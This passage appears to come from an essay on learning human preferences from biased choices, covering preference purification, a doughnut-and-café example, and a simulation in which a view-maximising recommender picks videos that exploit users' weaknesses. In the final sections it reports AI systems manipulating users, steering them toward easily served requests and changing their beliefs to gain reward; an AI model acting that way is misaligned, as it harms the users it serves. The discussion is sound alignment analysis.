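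The extra detail helps the learner deal with new products, but it doesn't show which weight on taste is correct. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that there may be no correct weight, because people sometimes can't say which of two very different goods matters more. They recommend that a general assistant follow standards for a good assistant instead of trying to maximise its user's preferences. A good assistant might mention the café to someone who had asked for help with their diet, and just fetch the doughnut for someone who hadn't.

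### Is there a true preference to recover?

Infante and colleagues have a more basic objection, to what they call preference purification, in which economists treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen without them. They argue that this assumes an inner rational agent, with complete and consistent preferences, trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Nobody has explained how such an agent would form its preferences.

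In one thought experiment, a man called Joe chooses between cream cake and fruit in a cafeteria, and takes whichever is nearer the front of the counter. SuperReasoner is like Joe except that he has unlimited attention, information, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows how much better the fruit is for his health and how much more he would enjoy the cake. If these facts don't determine which is better overall, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking the one in front. In that case, removing all of Joe's errors would leave his choices as inconsistent as before.

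The objection applies to Evans and colleagues' learner, which assumes the walker has fixed tastes underneath the impatience, and to Kleinberg and colleagues' System 2. Infante and colleagues add that the mind's automatic processes are probably much older than its deliberate ones. Deliberation may have evolved to help the older system with hard problems, so there is little reason to expect it to have a full set of preferences of its own.

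Some choices still count as mistakes under this argument. Infante and colleagues accept that people make a mistake when confusing tariffs lead them to pay more for the same energy. A gambler who wants money and takes a disguised loss for a win makes a similar error. Infante and colleagues also allow that a model with two systems may suit drug users who repeatedly try to quit. But they deny that a small child who wants chocolate is mistaken, because the chocolate really is pleasant. A parent may be right to limit the chocolate, but that doesn't show that the child secretly wanted something else.

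*The econ within or the econ above* argues that purification doesn't need an inner agent, only structural rationality, which is about how well a person's attitudes fit together. This would work for a customer who says every evening that they want to stop eating doughnuts, since the doughnuts conflict with a stable aim, but it would do less for Joe, who has no such aim. *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* identifies two ways to get from people's choices to what is good for them. One requires an answer that doesn't depend on context, and the other, consumer sovereignty, defers to the person. The two easily conflict over doughnuts, because deferring to a customer whose own judgement changes at the shop door gives different answers inside and outside the shop.

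The objection is most persuasive where people have no settled view, which may be true of many everyday snacks. A learner should therefore be able to infer that a customer has no overall preference between doughnuts and the café, because if it has to rank them, it will output a preference the customer doesn't have.

### When the learner sets out the doughnuts

A system that learns how cues affect people also learns how to use them. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) simulates a website that offers each user one video a day from a choice of 1,000. The chance that the user watches to the end is exp(−*a*² − *b*²), where *a* is the distance between the video and the user's preferences, and *b* is the distance between the video's tricks, such as cliffhangers, and the user's weaknesses. The value of watching is 10 − 100*a*², and the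 value of doing something else is zero.

A video with *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.6 is worth 6 to the user, who finishes it 67% of the time. A video with *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.1 is worth −15, but the user finishes it 77% of the time, so a system that maximises completed views will choose it over the first. Across 150 simulated users, a system that had full information about them and maximised completed views reached a completion rate of about 77%, with an average value to the user of about −2.4. A system that had the same information but always picked the video the user would like best reached a completion rate of about 46%, with an average value of about +3.

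Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it is safer for an AI system to learn people's values directly than to learn their biases and deduce their values from behaviour. The simulation supports the warning about biases, but the system in it received the users' values as numbers. A real system has to learn them, and Evans and colleagues' method estimates the temptation and the preference together. A system that uses this method to find that the smell of doughnuts adds 2.39 can also predict that an open bakery door will raise sales from 27% to 80%.

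Such a system may exploit this without being told to. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that an assistant that gets more reward in some situations than in others has an incentive to bring about the more rewarding ones, for instance by persuading users to ask for things that are easy to provide. An assistant rewarded for filling orders might direct customers past the doughnut shop. It could also change what customers believe and want, as the warm chatbots in Kirk and colleagues' trial did.

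The learner doesn't always need to know whether a customer is tempted or changeable. If lunch is delivered to an office with no doughnuts in sight, both kinds of customer want the café meal, and a service that takes orders the day before can satisfy both. They need different treatment only at the shop, where a doughnut would be a mistake for the tempted customer and the right lunch for the changeable one. But a system that also plans the customer's walk decides whether they pass the shop. Its choice of route therefore determines which lunch a changeable customer will want.
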